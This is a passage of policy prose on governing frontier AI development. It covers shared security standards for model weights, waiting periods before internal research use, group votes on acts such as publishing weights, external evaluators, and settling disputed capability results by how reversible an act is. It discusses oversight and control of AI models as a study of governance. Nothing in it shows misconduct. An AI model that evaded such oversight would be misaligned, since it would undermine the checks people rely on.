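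The group would agree on the security standard and the waiting period once, so a developer that met them would not need a vote to start training. The one change to the earlier conclusion about training runs is that a developer that fails the security standard should need a joint decision before training starts. A developer can normally keep a finished model to itself, but it may lose that choice as soon as training ends if it cannot protect the weights.

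A harmless model would pass through all three stages with some extra security work and, at most, a wait before its developer used it for AI research. Customers could have hosted access during that wait. A model with a dangerous ability would also remain available for most purposes, because the group would vote on listed acts such as publishing its weights, not on whether the model should exist.

Someone would have to check the measurements and how developers use their models internally. Amodei proposes evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, which would help, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. They could confirm that a developer had not distorted its loss and see whether it was using a new model for research before the waiting period ended. Lifland supports this access but thinks contested judgements about risk are unavoidable given the current state of the science.

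The group could handle some of those disputes by treating uncertain results differently depending on whether the act can be reversed. If two laboratories disagree about whether a model could carry out a whole cyberattack, the developer could still host the model under close monitoring, since it could withdraw the model if the more worrying result proved correct. The developer should not rely on the more reassuring result to publish the weights without a vote.
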